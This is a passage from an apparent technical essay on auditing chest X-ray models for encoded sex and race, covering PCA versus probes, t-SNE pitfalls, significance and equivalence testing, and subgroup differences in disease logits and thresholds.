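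$$C = W + p(1-p)^2\,\delta\delta^\top + (1-p)p^2\,\delta\delta^\top = W + p(1-p)\,\delta\delta^\top .$$

The variance along a unit vector $u$ is therefore $u^\top W u + p(1-p)(u\cdot\delta)^2$, so PCA can rank a direction high because the groups differ along it or because patients vary along it for any other reason.

A linear probe looks for the weights $v$ that make $(v\cdot\delta)^2 / (v^\top W v)$ as large as possible. The best choice is $v = W^{-1}\delta$, and the maximum is

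$$d^2 = \delta^\top W^{-1}\delta .$$

If both groups are normally distributed along the probe's direction, the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $d$ is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. Greater spread within the groups raises a direction's rank in PCA but makes the direction less useful to the probe.

Suppose an embedding has 1,024 independent features and the sample has equal numbers of men and women. Only feature 5 differs between the sexes, by 3 units.

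| Feature | Within-group variance | Sex difference | Total variance | Share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 44.6% |
| 2 | 40 | 0 | 40 | 17.8% |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 8.9% |
| 4 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 4.5% |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 3.25 | 1.4% |
| 6 to 1,024, each | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02% |

The features are independent, so each principal component is one feature. The means for men and women are 3 standard deviations apart on feature 5, which gives the probe an AUROC of 0.98. Components 1 to 4 account for 76% of the variance, and men and women have identical distributions on all of them. A plot of those four components would therefore show no difference between the sexes, while a plot of component 5 would show two distinct humps.

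If the same standardised difference were on feature 1, the means for the two sexes would be 30 units apart, because that feature has a standard deviation of 10. The variance of feature 1 would rise to 325, or 73% of the total, and the plot would show two clouds side by side, although the probe's AUROC would still be 0.98.

A group difference adds even less variance when the groups are unequal in size. If one group makes up only 7% of the images, a difference of 3 on feature 5 raises that feature's variance only to 1.6, or 0.7% of the total. A probe trained on enough patients still reaches an AUROC of 0.98.

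Standardising each feature first doesn't help in this example. Every feature would then have a variance of 1, so the sex feature would account for 0.1% of the total variance, and chance variation in the sample would determine the order of the components.

Chang (1983), in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture*, proved for a mixture of two normal groups that principal components with larger eigenvalues don't necessarily carry more information about the difference between the groups. In one of his generated datasets, the information was concentrated in the components with the largest and the smallest eigenvalues. Jolliffe (2002), in the chapter *Principal Components Used with Other Multivariate Techniques*, describes a satellite-imaging dataset with seven variables, in which the seventh component held less than 0.1% of the variation but was important for telling types of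 land cover apart. *Large-Sample Properties of Blind Estimation of the Linear Discriminant Using Projection Pursuit* (2021) simulated two groups in three dimensions and compared PCA with methods that search for skewed or unusually peaked directions, and only PCA chose a direction with no information about the groups.

Chang's work also gives the auditor a better way to search. For each component $k$, with direction $u_k$ and eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, compute

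$$\theta_k = \frac{(u_k\cdot\delta)^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

The separation between the groups on a component increases with $\theta_k$. In the example, $\theta_5$ is 9/3.25 = 2.77 and all the others are zero. Components are uncorrelated, so the auditor can assess them one at a time, and a chart of all 1,024 values shows which components encode an attribute even when no scatter plot does. The values for the last components may be too high because, as Jolliffe notes, samples tend to underestimate small eigenvalues, and dividing by a value that is too small exaggerates $\theta_k$. The auditor can guard against this by checking the separation on patients who were not in the PCA sample.

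### Six CLIP-based models

In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) got conflicting answers from PCA plots and classifiers applied to the same embeddings. CLIP is a training method that gives an image and its matching text, here a radiology report, similar embeddings. The researchers tested six published models on 8,950 MIMIC-CXR images whose reports had a findings section.

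The PCA plots, coloured by sex, race and age, showed no clear pattern. But the models' disease detection differed between age groups, which gave the researchers reason to doubt the plots. They therefore trained three simple classifiers on the image embeddings: a linear probe, a k-nearest-neighbour classifier (k-NN), which predicts a patient's group from the most similar embeddings, and an MLP with one hidden layer. They kept each patient's images in a single split. Each cell of the table gives the average AUROC for sex, race and age, in that order.

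| Model | Linear probe | k-NN | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP | 0.59, 0.67, 0.75 | 0.71, 0.55, 0.65 | 0.94, 0.75, 0.80 |
| BioViL | 0.79, 0.45, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.88, 0.70, 0.77 |
| BioViL-T | 0.65, 0.54, 0.65 | 0.56, 0.54, 0.62 | 0.86, 0.67, 0.78 |
| MedImageInsight | 0.98, 0.78, 0.87 | 0.82, 0.62, 0.77 | 0.97, 0.80, 0.84 |
| CheXzero | 0.75, 0.66, 0.76 | 0.65, 0.53, 0.69 | 0.93, 0.69, 0.78 |
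| CXR-CLIP | 0.97, 0.82, 0.84 | 0.89, 0.55, 0.58 | 0.97, 0.80, 0.80 |

MedImageInsight is a real case close to the worked example. Its linear probe reached 0.98 for sex and 0.78 for race, but its plots showed neither. The plots' design probably made this more likely, because they show image and report embeddings together, and in four of the six models, including MedImageInsight, the two kinds lie far apart. If a single PCA covered both, the gap between images and text would contribute its own large $p(1-p)\delta\delta^\top$ term, which would take up much of a two-dimensional plot and leave little room for differences among patients. An auditor should fit PCA to the image embeddings alone.

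The k-NN classifier did little better than chance on race for almost every model. It relies on distances, which depend most on the directions with the most variance, so k-NN, like PCA, probably misses some low-variance signals.

Race in BioViL is harder to interpret. The linear probe scored 0.45, below chance, while the MLP reached 0.70. An auditor who had run only a PCA plot and a linear probe would have reported that race was absent. Race could be encoded in a way that no linear probe can detect, but I suspect at least some of the linear probes were badly fitted. For CheXzero, Sourget and colleagues' linear probe reached only 0.75 for sex, whereas Yang and colleagues' logistic regression on the same model's embeddings reached 0.92, about the same as the MLP in the table. The two studies used different MIMIC-CXR images, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

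Sourget and colleagues also compared the average embeddings of pairs of patient groups, one dimension at a time. The differences were small and spread over many dimensions, unlike the gap between image and text embeddings, which was concentrated in a few. They suggest that correcting subgroup bias may therefore require more global methods. But the difference between two averages is always a single direction in the embedding space, even when it involves many dimensions, so methods that remove directions, such as linear erasure, don't need it to be concentrated in a few.

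These results don't show that the models use the encoded information to detect disease. The researchers had the models detect six conditions without further training, by comparing each image with short text descriptions. CXR-CLIP's embeddings gave the highest linear-probe score for race (0.82), but its average disease AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. MedCLIP had the best average, 0.83.

### Clusters that come from something else

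A plot can also show a subgroup difference because a component encodes something other than race or sex that is more common in one group, such as a particular imaging view.

Suppose that component 1 separates bedside (AP) images from standing (PA) images by 2 standard deviations, and that race makes no difference within either view. If 65% of one group's images and 50% of the other's are AP, the groups' averages on component 1 differ by 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 standard deviations. The largest gap between their cumulative curves is 0.10. With 1,000 independent images per group, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of about 0.00006, which would remain significant after the correction for 30 tests. The difference between the groups is real, but it comes from the mix of views, so an auditor would be wrong to conclude that the network had detected race in the patients' anatomy.

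Pooling hospitals has a similar effect. If an auditor combined the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR test images that Glocker and colleagues used, 80% of the Black patients' images would come from MIMIC-CXR, compared with 59% of the White patients' and 27% of the Asian patients'. Any component that captured differences between the hospitals' equipment or image processing would also separate the racial groups.

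Age can also produce a difference between groups in an unmatched sample, because Black patients in the CheXpert test set are younger than White patients. A component with a correlation of 0.3 with age would differ by about 0.13 standard deviations between the two groups even if it encoded nothing about race beyond its association with age.

Treatment can also leave visible signs in an image. Sourget and colleagues found that five of the six models detected a collapsed lung better when the image showed a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Those models' embeddings probably encode drains, so a group that receives them more often would look different in a plot.

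*Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) recommends colouring the points by metadata such as collection site, date and sample quality to find other variables that could explain a difference between groups. For chest X-rays, I would add the view and the presence of support devices. Colouring only suggests an explanation, so the auditor should then repeat the race or sex comparison within a single view or hospital. If the difference disappears, the view or the hospital accounts for it. If the groups still differ, something else is involved, possibly a variable that nobody recorded.

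### Drawing order and axes

Some apparent differences come from the order in which the plotting software draws the points. Where points overlap, the one drawn last covers the others. Suppose points in the crowded centre of a plot are stacked ten deep and 7% of them are Black patients. If the software draws Black patients last, a Black patient will be on top of every stack that contains at least one, which is 52% of stacks. Black patients would then seem to make up half of the centre. If the software draws them first, they almost disappear from it.

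De Bodt and colleagues recommend smaller, more transparent points, drawing larger groups before smaller ones, and randomising the drawing order. For an audit, random order seems safest, because a group always drawn last looks more common than it is. Drawing equal numbers from each group, as Glocker and colleagues did, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The scale of the axes also matters. In the worked example, component 1 has a variance of 100 and component 2 a variance of 40, so patients are spread about 1.6 times as widely along component 1. Many plotting programs stretch both axes to fill the same space, which makes a difference on component 2 look as important as one on component 1. De Bodt and colleagues advise using the same scale on both axes and labelling each component with its share of the variance.

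The first two principal components can explain little of the variance. In one example, with genetic data on 3,450 people from 26 populations, they explained 5.8% together. Groups that overlap in such a plot may separate clearly on later components.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP layouts need separate rules

Many audits add a t-SNE or UMAP plot. These methods place images with similar embeddings near each other in two dimensions instead of projecting the embeddings onto fixed directions. Because they use distances in the full embedding, they can reveal groups that the leading principal components miss, but their plots are much easier to misread than plots of those components.

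For each image $i$, t-SNE converts the distances to all other images into probabilities of being a neighbour:

$$P_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)} .$$

t-SNE chooses $\sigma_i$ separately for each image so that every image has about the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. It then arranges the points in two dimensions so that their neighbour probabilities, computed with a different formula, match those in the original embedding as closely as possible. UMAP builds a graph that links each image to its nearest neighbours and looks for a layout that preserves the graph.

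In the t-SNE formula, adding a constant $c$ to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$, which cancels out. The plot can therefore look exactly the same whether two clusters are far apart relative to their size or barely differ. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, used this property to prove that nobody can infer the strength of a clustering from a t-SNE layout. They also built an altered copy of a real single-cell dataset with far weaker clusters, and its plot was almost indistinguishable from the original's.

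The layouts can also be unstable. Bergam and colleagues took 200 points that were all equally far apart, changed the squared distances by no more than about 1%, and got very different plots. They also drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the groups correctly. Adding a single point at the centre of the data removed the separation in the t-SNE plot but barely changed the PCA plot. UMAP was less sensitive to a single added point but just as unstable on the nearly equidistant data.

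A t-SNE plot can hide unusual patients. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE can't show a point as extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the original data. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA mostly kept the fraudulent records apart, while t-SNE mixed them in with the rest. t-SNE is therefore an unreliable way for an auditor to find a small, distinctive group of patients.

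The axes of a t-SNE plot have no meaning either. t-SNE depends only on the distances between points, so rotating the finished layout gives an equally good one. Rotation changes the marginal distributions along the axes, which makes them hard to interpret. Glocker and colleagues plotted these distributions for CXR Foundation and acknowledged that the orientation of the axes is somewhat arbitrary. They saw larger differences between sexes and racial groups for CXR Foundation than for their baseline, but they rightly ran their statistical tests only on the principal components.

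Researchers disagree about how useful these plots are. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, argue that reducing hundreds or thousands of dimensions to two inevitably distorts the data and makes such plots counterproductive for exploring it. Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that this conclusion relies on unsuitable measures of quality. They accept that t-SNE and UMAP do not preserve distances, but find that the plots preserve neighbourhoods and known classes well enough to be informative.

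If men and women form separate islands in a t-SNE plot, many patients probably have neighbours of their own sex in the full embedding, and a classifier trained on that embedding can confirm this. The width of the gap between the islands is not a reliable measure of how strongly the network encodes sex. A well-mixed plot is even weaker evidence of whether the network encodes sex. The single-task network's t-SNE plot showed no obvious pattern by sex, although the probe detected sex easily. In the multitask network, which was trained with sex and race labels, patients of the same sex, race and disease did form local groups.

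Analysts still misuse t-SNE and UMAP plots despite warnings. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers and interviewed 12 researchers who regularly use such methods and eight who study them. They found that analysts often use the plots to compare the distances between clusters or the density of clusters, which neither method represents well. The main reason was limited knowledge of the methods. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) also found that people commonly misread the distances between clusters.

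### What sample size does to a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each component removes the subjectivity of judging a plot by eye, but its p-value doesn't measure how large a difference is. The table shows the test's results when one group's normal distribution is shifted relative to the other's. The p-values assume that the images are independent and that the sample gap $D$ equals the true gap.

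| Shift (standard deviations) | AUROC | $D$ | p, 200 images per group | p, 1,000 per group | p, 10,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.40 | <0.000001 |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.004 | <0.000001 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.0008 | <0.000001 | <0.000001 |

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations is usually not statistically significant with 200 images per group but is highly significant with 10,000. Counts of significant tests from two audits are therefore comparable only if the audits use the same number of patients.

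The test also assumes that the images are independent, which they usually aren't in an audit, because patients have several X-rays and resampling with replacement repeats some images. For example, 1,000 images drawn at random with replacement from the 2,746 scans of Black patients in the CheXpert test set would include about 840 different images from at most about 600 patients. A gap of 0.07 has a p-value of 0.015 with 1,000 independent images per group and 0.11 with 600. The second p-value is closer to the truth if each patient's images are nearly identical. An auditor can avoid this problem by using one image per patient, or by shuffling the group labels between patients, as in the probe's control, and comparing the real gap with the gaps from the shuffled labels.

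A non-significant result doesn't show that two groups are equal, because the test can miss a difference large enough to matter to patients. With 30 tests and the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a comparison of 1,000 images per group is significant only if $D$ is above about 0.07 to 0.09, depending on how its p-value ranks among the 30. This corresponds to a shift of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. An upward shift of that size in one group's disease scores would raise its FPR from 0.20 to 0.26.

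### Effect sizes and equivalence tests

Reporting the size of each difference fixes the first of these problems. Useful measures are the difference between the group means in standard deviations, the AUROC of the component as a classifier for the group, and $D$. Each needs a confidence interval, which the auditor can get by resampling patients. Adding patients narrows the interval but does not make the difference larger.

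To show that two groups are similar, the auditor needs an equivalence test. The auditor chooses a margin in advance, such as 0.1 standard deviations, and concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole confidence interval for their difference lies within it. A wide interval makes that conclusion less likely, whereas in an ordinary test it makes a non-significant result more likely.

Askari and Golnari used this approach to test whether patients whose sex, race or age a network encodes more strongly are also easier to identify as members of its training set, which would be a privacy risk. They treated a correlation as equivalent to zero only if its 95% interval lay within ±0.1 and the encoding explained less than 1% of additional variance. All 72 of their CheXpert comparisons met both criteria. The largest correlation was 0.035, which would probably have been statistically significant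 in an ordinary test on 10,500 patients. In the NIH data, 22 of 28 comparisons met the correlation criterion. The six that failed all involved age and fully trained MLPs, with correlations from −0.09 to −0.15, which shows that the test can also reject equivalence.

Showing that two groups are equivalent takes many patients. Using one image from each of the 879 Black and 9,956 White patients in the CheXpert test set, the 95% interval for a difference in means extends about 0.07 standard deviations on either side. With an equivalence margin of 0.1, the observed difference would therefore have to be smaller than 0.03. If the smaller group has fewer than about 400 patients, even an observed difference of zero can't establish equivalence, and the auditor should report that there are too few patients to settle the question.

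The margin is a matter of judgement. For a disease score, the auditor can derive it from the change in error rates that a hospital would accept. The auditor can do the same for a principal component only if they also know how much weight the prediction layer gives it.

Equivalence on the plotted components also doesn't show that the groups are equivalent on the rest of the embedding. In the worked example, men and women are exactly equal on components 1 to 4, so with enough patients they would pass any equivalence test on those components, but the probe would still identify sex with an AUROC of 0.98.

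### A checklist for reading embedding plots

1. Read the share of variance on each axis, and compute $\theta_k$ for the components that the plot leaves out.
2. Check that the groups are the same size and match on age and disease.
3. Redraw the plot with small, transparent points in random order and the same scale on both axes.
4. Colour the points by view, hospital, age and support devices before colouring them by race or sex, and repeat any striking comparison within a single view or hospital.
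5. Make the same plot for a network trained to predict the attribute, to see what a strong encoding looks like.
6. In a t-SNE or UMAP plot, ignore the axes, the gaps between clusters and their sizes. Rerun the method with other settings, and confirm any cluster with a classifier on the full embedding.
7. Give each difference an effect size and an interval based on patients.
8. Print the probe's AUROC next to the plot, and describe an empty plot as "no visible difference on components 1 to 4", never as "not encoded".

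## Comparing disease logits across subgroups

The probe and the principal components describe the embedding before the prediction layer weights it. Comparing disease logits across subgroups also takes those weights into account.

### How much of a group difference reaches the score

For one condition, the logit is $z = w^\top h + b$, where $w^\top h$ is the dot product of the weights and the embedding. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so the difference between two groups' average logits is

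$$\bar z_1 - \bar z_2 = (w^\top\mu_1 + b) - (w^\top\mu_2 + b) = w^\top\delta, \qquad \delta = \mu_1 - \mu_2 .$$

The constant $b$ cancels, and the result holds whatever shape the distributions have. Suppose an embedding has three positions and the group averages differ by $\delta = (0.3, 0.6, 0)$. If the disease weights are $(2, -1, 0.5)$, the two vectors are at right angles and the groups' average scores differ by 0.6 − 0.6 + 0 = 0, although a probe could use the first two positions to tell the groups apart. With weights of $(2, 1, 0.5)$, the average scores would differ by 1.2, enough to move a patient's predicted probability of disease from 0.23 to 0.50.

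An exact right angle is unlikely in a trained network, so the auditor needs the size of the shift. Let $W$ be the covariance within the groups and $v = W^{-1}\delta$ the best linear probe, which separates the groups by $d$ standard deviations. Because $\delta = Wv$, the shift $w^\top\delta$ equals $w^\top W v$, the within-group covariance of the disease logit and the probe's score. Dividing by the logit's standard deviation gives

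$$\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top W w}} = \rho\, d,$$

where $\rho$ is the within-group correlation between the disease logit and the probe's score. In the CheXpert disease network, where $d$ is about 1.1 for Black patients, a correlation of 0.2 would shift the logit by 0.22 standard deviations, and a correlation of zero would leave the average unchanged.

*Fairness via Representation Neutralization* (2021) uses a related measure, the cosine similarity between the weights of an attribute classifier and those of a task classifier. On Adult, a dataset of census records, its debiasing method lowered the similarity between "male" and the positive prediction from 0.272 to 0.075. Unlike the shift $w^\top\delta$, cosine similarity ignores correlations between embedding dimensions, so two perpendicular weight vectors can still give correlated scores.

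*Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) argues that neither subgroup metrics nor probes measure how closely the geometry of the disease representation matches demographic structure, and it proposes a new metric for the whole representation. For a single condition and a linear prediction layer, the dot product of the disease direction and the difference between the group averages already measures how far the two line up.

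An auditor with access to the weights should compute $w^\top\delta$ for every condition and every pair of groups. This takes seconds, and the result must equal the difference between the groups' average saved logits. If the two differ, the auditor has probably taken embeddings from the wrong layer or multiplied standardised embeddings by weights trained on raw ones. Some models, such as the CLIP-based ones, have no prediction layer. When such a model scores an image by comparing it with one text describing the disease and another describing its absence, the difference between the two text embeddings replaces $w$, provided that all image embeddings have the same norm.

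The shift measures only the difference in average logits. Suppose healthy patients in two groups have the same average logit, but the standard deviation is 1.2 times as large in the first group. A threshold that gives an FPR of 0.20 in the second group then gives 0.24 in the first. The auditor therefore needs to compare the whole distributions.

### Separating diseased from disease-free patients

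A plot of logits by group mixes two kinds of patient, and the mixture alone can make the groups differ. In the CheXpert test set, 40.7% of White patients' images and 32.7% of Black patients' images show a pleural effusion. Suppose a network treats the groups identically, with a TPR of 0.77 and an FPR of 0.20 in each. It then calls this share of the images positive:

- White: 0.407 × 0.77 + 0.593 × 0.20 = 43.2%
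- Black: 0.327 × 0.77 + 0.673 × 0.20 = 38.6%

The cumulative curves of the two groups' logits are therefore 0.046 apart at the threshold. This is also about the largest gap anywhere if the logits are normally distributed, with equal spread, among diseased and disease-free patients. With 1,000 independent patients per group, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires a gap of about 0.061 for significance at the 5% level, so it will usually not detect this difference. The required gap falls to 0.046 with 1,750 patients per group, and with well over that number the test will usually detect the difference. An auditor with a large enough sample would then report a racial difference in the logits of a network that has the same error rates for both groups.

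The average logits split in the same way. Let $\Delta_1$ be the difference between the groups' average logits among diseased patients and $\Delta_0$ the difference among disease-free ones. Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the groups' disease rates, $\bar\pi$ the average of the two, and $S$ the distance between diseased and disease-free patients' average logits, averaged over the groups. Then

$$w^\top\delta = \bar\pi\,\Delta_1 + (1-\bar\pi)\,\Delta_0 + (\pi_1 - \pi_2)\,S .$$

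The last term reflects how often each group has the disease. Resampling the test set to equal disease rates sets it to zero, but the other two terms can still cancel. For example, if both groups have a disease rate of 40%, and one group's diseased patients score 0.3 standard deviations too low while its disease-free patients score 0.2 too high, the overall shift is 0.4 × (−0.3) + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0. Yet if the other group's diseased and disease-free averages are 1.58 standard deviations apart, its AUROC is 0.87 and the affected group's is 0.78.

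The procedure that follows from this has four steps.

1. On the resampled test set, draw each group's logits for one condition as curves of equal area, and compute $w^\top\delta$.
2. Draw the same curves for the diseased patients only, then for the disease-free patients only.
3. Express each within-class difference in standard deviations, with an interval from redrawing patients.
4. Mark the decision threshold on the plots and read off each group's TPR and FPR.

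If the logits of two subgroups differ by the same amount among diseased patients as among disease-free patients, one subgroup's whole distribution is shifted. This changes the subgroup's error rates at a shared threshold but not the ranking of its patients. If the two differences are unequal, the network also ranks one subgroup's patients better than the other's.

Patients with the same disease label can still differ across subgroups. "Disease-free" here means free of one condition, and many images without an effusion show other findings that may raise the effusion score. In the CheXpert test set, 17% of Black patients' effusion-free images have no finding at all, compared with 14% of White patients'. In MIMIC-CXR, the figures are 43% and 39%. Diseased patients also differ in severity, which the labels don't record. If radiologists overlook effusions more often in one group, more of that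 group's sick patients will be labeled "disease-free" and included in that curve.

### The effusion scores of Black patients

Glocker and colleagues compared the groups' logits for "no finding" and pleural effusion on CheXpert, using the same tests and correction as for the principal components.

| Network and logit | White/Asian | Asian/Black | Black/White | Male/female |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-task, "no finding" | 0.031 | 0.00098 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
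| Single-task, effusion | 1.00 | <0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.24 |
| Multitask, "no finding" | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | 0.70 | 0.00085 |
| Multitask, effusion | 0.75 | 0.00017 | 0.018 | 0.034 |

In the single-task network, Asian patients' "no finding" logits differ from those of the other two racial groups, as do Black patients' effusion logits. Neither logit differs significantly between the sexes. The plots also show a slight shift in Black patients' effusion scores, which the researchers connect with this group's lower TPR and FPR.

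The multitask network, which learned sex and race along with disease, shows significant differences in six of eight comparisons, including both comparisons between the sexes. The single-task network shows four. At least for sex, Glocker and colleagues' own tests weaken their interpretation of the multitask network's logit plots. They take the absence of an obvious pattern in those plots as a sign that race and sex are not relevant to detecting disease here.

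The p-values don't give the size of the effusion shift, but the published error rates do, with one assumption. Suppose that each group's logits are normally distributed among diseased and among disease-free patients, with the same standard deviation throughout. A class whose average is $m$ standard deviations above the threshold then has a share $\Phi(m)$ of its patients called positive. The shift between two groups is

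$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{White}}) - \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{TPR}_{\text{Black}})$$

among diseased patients, and the same expression with the FPRs among disease-free ones. Applied to the effusion results, it gives these figures.

| Test set | White TPR/FPR | Black TPR/FPR | Shift, diseased | Shift, disease-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, original | 0.77/0.21 | 0.71/0.16 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| CheXpert, resampled | 0.78/0.21 | 0.72/0.18 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
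| MIMIC-CXR, original | 0.84/0.22 | 0.79/0.15 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| MIMIC-CXR, resampled | 0.85/0.22 | 0.80/0.16 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

On the original CheXpert images, Black patients' effusion scores are about a fifth of a standard deviation lower whether or not they have an effusion. Because this is a pure shift, the groups' AUROCs are equal at 0.86. After resampling for age and disease, the shift shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations among disease-free patients but stays the same among diseased patients, so the network separates Black patients with and without effusion slightly less well. Assuming equal spread implies resampled AUROCs of 0.87 for White patients and between 0.85 and 0.86 for Black patients, close to the reported 0.87 and 0.85.

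The difference in ranking is much less certain than the shift. Rounding each rate to two decimals can move a shift by 0.03 or 0.04, so rounding could account for nearly all of the gap between 0.19 and 0.11. Sampling error is larger. The test set has 897 effusion images from Black patients, and the reported interval for their TPR, 0.68 to 0.74, corresponds to about 0.09 either way in the shift. Resampling can't reduce this error because it adds no patients. In MIMIC-CXR, which has twice as many effusion images from Black patients, the two resampled shifts are nearly equal, and the AUROC is 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients.

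Swapping the training sets did not remove the shift. On the Stanford images, the network trained in Boston had a TPR and FPR of 0.74 and 0.20 for White patients and 0.69 and 0.17 for Black patients, which correspond to shifts of 0.15 and 0.11. On the Boston images, the network trained at Stanford had shifts of 0.24 and 0.31. Something common to both datasets must therefore produce lower effusion scores for Black patients. The cause could be smaller effusions, a different mix of other findings, or a labelling habit. Both networks could also have learned to use race, because effusions are rarer among Black patients in both training sets. Comparing logits cannot show which of these explanations is correct.

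### The same comparison on 133 classifiers

Results from one network and two labels may not generalize. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) fitted 133 disease classifiers to the frozen features of 13 public image encoders, which serve as backbones. Of these classifiers, 117 are for chest X-rays, one for each combination of nine encoders and 13 findings. The other 16 detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma.

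Each classifier is a logistic regression with one threshold for all patients, set to detect 80% of positive validation images. For every classifier the researchers took the difference between the racial group with the highest AUROC and the one with the lowest, and did the same for TPR and FPR. Such a difference is above zero even when the groups are truly equal, because each group's value contains noise. To see how large it would be by chance, they redrew the test patients 1,000 times with all of their images, subtracted each group's observed value from its redrawn ones, and recorded the remaining spread. These are the race results within each hospital:

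| | MIMIC-CXR | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC: significant differences | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| AUROC: median difference (expected by chance) | 0.060 (0.046) | 0.034 (0.033) |
| FPR: significant differences | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| FPR: median difference (expected by chance) | 0.118 (0.038) | 0.059 (0.029) |

In the median Boston classifier, one racial group has 12 more false positives per 100 images without the finding than another. Racial differences in true positive rate were not significant at either hospital, probably because far fewer images are positive than negative.

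The lowest FPR and the lowest TPR often occur in the same group, as they would if that group's scores were shifted downward. In CheXpert, Black patients had the lowest FPR in 68 of the 117 classifiers and the lowest TPR in 69, which matches the effusion result in Glocker and colleagues' network. In MIMIC-CXR, the group with the lowest FPR also had the lowest TPR in 60 classifiers, compared with about 29 expected if the two rankings were unrelated. A low FPR at a shared threshold therefore does not show that a classifier works better for that group.

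Lotfinia and colleagues also compared patients in the same age band, with the same X-ray view, at the same hospital, and the average difference in false positive rate was still significant in 88 classifiers. They did not match the groups on other findings, so some of the difference may come from which other diseases appear in the images without the target disease.

Pooling the two hospitals would have led to a different conclusion, because 40 of the 117 classifiers then ranked patients significantly better in some racial groups than in others. But all of the Hispanic patients and three quarters of the Black patients came from Boston, while three quarters of the Asian patients came from Stanford, so the pooled comparison was partly a comparison of hospitals.

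An encoder with random weights gave the same pattern. Within the hospitals, its FPR difference was significant for all 13 findings, with a median of 0.093, compared with 0.092 for the public encoders, and none of its AUROC differences were significant. Another 22 encoders, which the researchers pretrained with three different methods, did no better, and balancing the pretraining images by race still gave a median of 0.096. Classifiers' scores can therefore be shifted even when the encoder has learned nothing about race or X-rays. However, every classifier learned from the same disease labels, so a bias in those labels, or a difference in disease rates, would affect all of them alike.

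The AUROC result is weaker than "none of 117" suggests. In MIMIC-CXR, the median classifier would have needed an AUROC difference of 0.082 to reach significance even before the correction for multiple tests. When the researchers added random noise to one group's scores until its AUROC gap was typically 0.042, the test detected the difference 25% of the time. At a typical gap of 0.078, it did so 64% of the time. The test would almost always miss a gap of 0.02, like the one in the resampled effusion results. The data show that racial differences in FPR are larger than chance can explain and that differences in ranking are not large, but they don't show that the ranking is equal. Lotfinia and colleagues make the same point and recommend equivalence tests.

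The results for sex were similar, except in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. FPR differed significantly between the sexes in 93 classifiers in MIMIC-CXR and 55 in CheXpert, but AUROC did not differ significantly in either dataset. In PadChest, AUROC differed significantly in 8 of 54 classifiers, seven of which detect an enlarged heart.

The study also shuffled race among the patients, so that any difference in FPR between races was due to chance. A test that treated every image as independent was still significant 52% of the time. Resampling whole patients reduced this to the expected 5%.

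### One threshold or several

If one group's scores are shifted, a shared threshold gives that group a different trade-off between missed disease and false alarms. On the original CheXpert images, the network misses 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients, but it also raises fewer false alarms for Black patients. Lowering the threshold for Black patients by 0.19 standard deviations would give them the White patients' rates without retraining. In this test set, that would detect roughly 50 more of the 897 effusion images and add roughly 90 false alarms among the 1,849 images without an effusion.

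When the ranking differs too, no single threshold for the group can match both the TPR and the FPR. On the resampled images, White patients have a TPR of 0.78 and an FPR of 0.21. Lowering the threshold for Black patients by 0.19 matches the TPR but gives an FPR of 0.23, while lowering it by 0.11 matches the FPR but gives a TPR of 0.76.

Rescaling a group's scores has the same effect as moving its threshold. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit pipeline for clinical risk models, multiplies each group's logits by one fitted number and adds another, so that the probabilities match the disease rates observed in that group. This doesn't change the order of patients within the group, so the group's AUROC stays the same. The pipeline then picks a threshold for each group that makes the error rates as similar as possible while keeping overall accuracy at 96% or more of its original value.

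Changing thresholds can also leave most cases undetected. Pham and Nguyen (2026), in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?*, studied rare findings on chest X-rays, for which a model may rank patients acceptably and still put most patients with the finding below the threshold. Choosing thresholds more carefully helped the worst-off groups by sex, age, race and insurance, but only cut the overall share of missed cases from 0.866 to 0.741.

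Whether thresholds should differ by group at all is disputed, and the dispute is mostly about what a score should mean. A score is calibrated within a group if, among that group's patients with a probability of 0.30, 30% have the disease. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) proves that when scores are calibrated within every group, the threshold that minimises the total cost of errors is the same for all of them:

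$$t = \frac{c_{\mathrm{FP}}}{c_{\mathrm{FP}} + c_{\mathrm{FN}}},$$

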